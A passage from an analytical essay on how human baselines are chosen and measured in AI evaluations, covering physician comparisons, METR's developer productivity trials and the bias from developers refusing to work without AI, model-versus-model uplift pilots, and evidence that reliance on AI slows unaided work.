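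The same rule, applied to the physicians, would shrink MAI-DxO's lead considerably. If each physician with reference materials solves 36% of hard cases and two physicians make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in 59%, which cuts the lead from 47 points to 24. The true figure for pairs is lower because some cases are too hard for nearly every physician. If physicians solved 60% of one half of the cases and 12% of the other, it would be 53% (own calculations).

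But the rule makes more sense in research than in medicine. *TasteVal*'s participants can check how well a submission does on validation data, so an employer with two submissions could usually tell which is better. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses doesn't know which is right, and may need more tests or a third opinion. Counting a pair of physicians as correct whenever either is correct gives them credit for choosing the right diagnosis, which they have not done.

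*TasteVal*'s experts are highly skilled, but the test may not have shown what distinguishes the very best researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted final submissions by novelty. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method structurally. No submission from humans or models contained a structurally new component. The baseline therefore measures how well strong researchers apply and combine known methods in 40 hours of computing, and provides little evidence about who would come up with a new one.

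The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Judging results well probably matters more in ordinary research, where nobody supplies a clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The expert baseline came from the version with scores, and the experts might also have done worse without them.

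### Whom to choose and what to disclose

Several proposals for making human baselines less arbitrary address different problems. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults because they want to know how close AI is to people's general abilities. Their sample suits abilities that nearly everyone has, such as memory, attention and understanding other people. It would show whether a system has a weakness that most adults lack, which testing a group of 24 machine-learning researchers could not show.

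However, such a sample consists almost entirely of novices in any one profession. If one adult in 300 has trained as a physician, a sample of 300 people has a 37% chance of containing no physicians (own calculation). Burnell and colleagues recognise that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and recommend further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a score in the 99th percentile. They also say that their tests can't replace trials of real work, such as GDPval.

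They would give people and AI the same instructions and the same access to external tools. That rule is sensible for a memory test, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison in medicine. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, probably including much of the medical literature, so taking away a physician's textbooks removes information that the model still has in another form. The 22% figure is right for a test of what physicians know by heart, but 36% is better for a test of how well they diagnose.

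The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers whether a reader can tell what a developer's result means and doesn't prescribe a particular reference human. Under the standard, developers should describe the people in their human baseline and start from the threat that the test is supposed to measure. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and provide another point of comparison.

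Identifying the threat first helps researchers decide whom to recruit. Suppose they are concerned that a model could guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work. Outscoring novices on a laboratory troubleshooting test would mean little, because novices might get almost nothing right. Matching specialists would be more worrying, since it would suggest that the model can supply the expertise the untrained person lacks. Researchers would need an uplift study with novices to find out whether a novice could use that expertise.

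McCaslin and colleagues take their example of the undefined "above human average" from Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 115 human baselines and published a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting them. To ensure that a baseline supports the claim based on it, they recommend that researchers decide which population they want to describe, recruit enough people from it, give people and models equivalent tests, and report the uncertainty in both sets of results. By that standard, the MAI-DxO study can support the claim "better than general physicians working alone" but not "better than doctors".

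Readers may not learn the conditions of a comparison even when the paper discloses them. Nori and colleagues (2025) reported the physicians' jobs and experience, the time per case, and the ban on looking things up and the reason for it. They also listed the lack of specialists and reference materials among the study's limitations. But the abstract, which far more people read, reports four times the accuracy of generalist physicians and omits that the physicians worked without references.

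## When people no longer work without AI

Measuring uplift and timing benchmark tasks both require people who will work without AI. In software, they are becoming hard to recruit. Those who agree may also be slower than they were before they had AI, so "an experienced engineer working without AI" may describe a different reference human in 2026 than it did in 2024.

### METR's second trial

METR ran into this problem when it tried to update its randomised study of developers working on their own projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the new trial, which began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, METR randomly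 chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero. If AI helps least in large, mature projects, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones. They gained less, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

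METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as "now unreliable".

The main reason is that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

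METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who values an hour at $100 would gain $50 from each extra hour of unaided work at the old rate and lose $50 at the new one (own calculation). METR thinks the pay cut contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Working time has also become harder to record, because some developers work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose an issue would take an hour by hand. An agent also takes an hour, but the developer spends only 15 minutes of it on instructions and checking, and the other 45 on a different task. Recording 60 minutes would suggest that the agent saved no time, while recording 15 would suggest that it saved 75%. The 15-minute figure is closer to the truth, but it leaves out any time lost switching between tasks.

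### How refusals hide a speed-up

An invented example shows how refusals lower the measured effect. A developer has ten issues, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five still take 100 minutes, three take 80 and two take 20. The average with AI is 78 minutes, a saving of 22%.

The developer is unwilling to do the last two by hand and leaves them out. The remaining eight average 92.5 minutes with AI, so the measured saving is 7.5%. Random assignment can't correct for the missing issues, because METR can only randomise the ones that developers submit. The 7.5% is accurate for those eight issues but not for the developer's work as a whole.

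If a second developer would save 50% on every task and therefore refuses to take part, the average saving for the two is 36%, but the trial still measures 7.5%, about a fifth of that.

Abandoning an issue after random assignment is worse, because the issues with and without AI are then no longer comparable. One developer in METR's trial finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Suppose, as a milder case, that a developer's four issues without AI would take 60, 80, 100 and 160 minutes, and the developer gives up on the longest. The average without AI then falls from 100 minutes to 80. If the issues with AI average 92.5 minutes, AI seems to make the work take 16% longer, although it makes the work faster. Adjusting for forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, corrects this only if the developer had expected the abandoned issue to be long.

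The size of the bias in METR's data depends on how much the missing tasks differed from the rest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If a third of all tasks were missing and AI would have saved 12% on those too, the overall saving would be only 8%. For the overall saving to be 30%, AI would have to save 78% on the missing tasks (own calculations). A saving that large is possible, since the developer who spoke of two hours instead of 20 expected to save 90%, but developers in the first trial greatly overestimated what AI saved them.

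METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. That is reasonable when considering only refusals, but other changes could inflate the estimates. Some developers reported that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they settled for lower quality or less testing and documentation with AI, some of the time saved came from doing less work.

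The loss of unaided speed that Rush warned of after the first trial could also increase the saving that a new trial measures. Suppose an issue that took 100 minutes unaided in early 2025 now takes the same person 110 minutes unaided, or 90 with AI. A new trial would find a saving of 18%, but the saving against the person's old speed is only 10% (own calculation). The 18% figure is relevant to an employer thinking of taking AI away, and the 10% figure to anyone asking how much more developers get done than they used to.

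METR listed several ways to redesign the trial. More developers might follow the rules if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

Questionnaires avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they again rely on people to judge their own speed, which they often get wrong. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about a hypothetical payment for going without AI tools, which lets researchers measure reluctance. The survey also separates speed from value. Using AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten by hand is a large gain in speed, but little gain in value if nobody needed the chart.

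### Comparing a new model with an older one

Researchers can avoid most refusals by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. METR piloted this approach in November 2026, as Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

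Because the task is fixed, people also can't withhold work that suits AI. But hardly anyone can have a maintainer's knowledge of the code when everyone does the same task, so the participants are closer to METR's contractors than to the developers in its trials. The task of making a script faster also has a clear score, and agents tend to do well on such work.

The comparison cannot show how much faster people are with AI than without it, because the pilot's result would be the same whether Opus 4.6 slowed people down or sped them up. If people with Opus 4.6 worked at 0.84 times their unaided speed, as the developers in the 2025 trial did with earlier models, those with Fable 5 would work at about 1.5 times their unaided speed. If Opus 4.6 made people three times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them more than five times as fast (own calculations).

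Researchers could link such comparisons by testing each new model against the one before. Three successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would multiply to 5.8 times. But errors would multiply too, and if each figure were 20% too high, the total would be 73% too high (own calculations). People who have moved to a newer model may also be out of practice at working around the older one's weaknesses, which would exaggerate each measured speed-up.

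A large saving in time can also come with a small improvement in the result. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 in eight hours of work. People with the newer model get it to 40 minutes after 4.4 hours and to 38 by the end of the eight hours. They reach the same point 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 5% less time to run. METR's result also measures only hours of human attention, which don't reflect the agents' running time or cost.

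Evidence from ordinary work shows much smaller differences between models. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 users of Claude Opus 4.8. During the suspension, the Fable 5 users mostly switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

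That doesn't contradict METR's pilot. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged before Fable 5 came out, so the share could hardly rise, and it doesn't measure how many hours each one took. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the merges were made by the developer who wrote the pull request, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the model in METR's comparison.

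Hua's count of finished work is more informative. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). If they had worked 1.8 times as fast on everything, they could have finished 80% more. But these upgrades involved different models from those in the pilot, and people may spend the time they save on other things. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. In METR's pilot, by contrast, there was always more running time to cut, so a stronger model had more room to improve the result.

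*Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, proposes a further comparison between a new model working alone and people using the previous one. If the new model did as well, an employer would gain little by keeping a person on the task with the older model. The post cites chess, where AI alone was stronger than the best players by 2005, but people working with AI remained stronger than AI alone until about 2007. By 2017, adding a person no longer helped.

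Another option is to estimate the unaided person's time instead of measuring it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long a task would have taken someone in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing people who do it with the latest AI. Testing fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 per new model. This reference human would stay the same from year to year, like the model drivers in the UN's rules, but any error in the estimated 80 hours would carry over in full to the uplift.

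### Timing tasks with people used to AI

*Cyborg evals* claims that tasks which took people eight hours in 2024 now take them 20 because engineers have come to depend on AI, but the post gives no measurements. If this were true, human times measured for benchmarks now would be 2.5 times as long as those measured in 2024.

Longer human times mean longer horizons. The times METR collected for its original study wouldn't change, so the distortion would come from adding new tasks, and METR mainly needs long ones. Suppose the best agents go from a horizon of eight hours to 16 in 3.6 months, measured against 2024's engineers. If METR kept its old times for tasks of up to eight hours and timed longer ones with people who take 2.5 times as long, the 16 hours would become 40. Agents would then seem to have doubled their horizon every 1.6 months (own calculation).

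METR's practice of counting only successful attempts could hide some of this slowdown. Suppose three people in 2024 finished a task in 6, 8 and 12 hours, a geometric mean of 8.3 hours. Three equally able people in 2026 work 25% slower without AI and would need 7.5, 10 and 15 hours, but the slowest gives up. The geometric mean for the other two is 8.7 hours, close to the 2024 figure, but it would have been 10.4 hours if all three had finished (own calculations). People who are used to AI may well give up sooner, so the measured times could greatly understate how much they have slowed down.

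The effect on METR's chart has probably been small so far, because the times for most of its longest tasks were estimated rather than measured. But estimates of how long a person would need without AI increasingly depend on someone's memory of working that way, and new timings are becoming a less reliable way to check those estimates.

The evidence that people get slower is indirect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used AI got 57% right and the others got 74%. But the study excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed far more weak solvers from the group without AI. A second experiment fixed this, and the scores were 71% for those who had used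 AI and 77% for the others. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

These participants had used the AI for about ten minutes and earned nothing extra for correct answers, so their situation was very different from that of a programmer with ten years' experience and a bonus for finishing. The result is better evidence that people stop trying when they suddenly lose help than that professionals lose skills over the years.

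An experiment by Shen and Tamkin is closer to software work. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers given AI in that experiment learned an unfamiliar code library less well than those without it. This could affect baseliners even if they have forgotten nothing, because an engineer who has always used a tool through AI may have to learn it during the test.

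The best-known evidence from experienced professionals is a study, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), of 19 specialists who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not clearly decline. The study therefore shows at most that a loss of skill is possible.

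METR could test the claim about engineers by having new baseliners repeat tasks that it timed in 2024. If individual times vary by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, about 13 successful attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-fold slowdown. The same chance of detecting a 25% slowdown would require about 220 in each group (own calculations).

Recruiting people who have never relied on AI would not solve the problem. *Cyborg evals* notes that they are rare and no longer resemble the typical working engineer. It mentions students who enter programming competitions as a possible source, but the short puzzles they solve are unlike professional projects of eight to 30 hours. Refusals would also skew the sample of baseliners, because the engineers most willing to work without AI for several days are probably those who depend on it least. Even a careful retest could therefore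 underestimate how much the others have slowed down.
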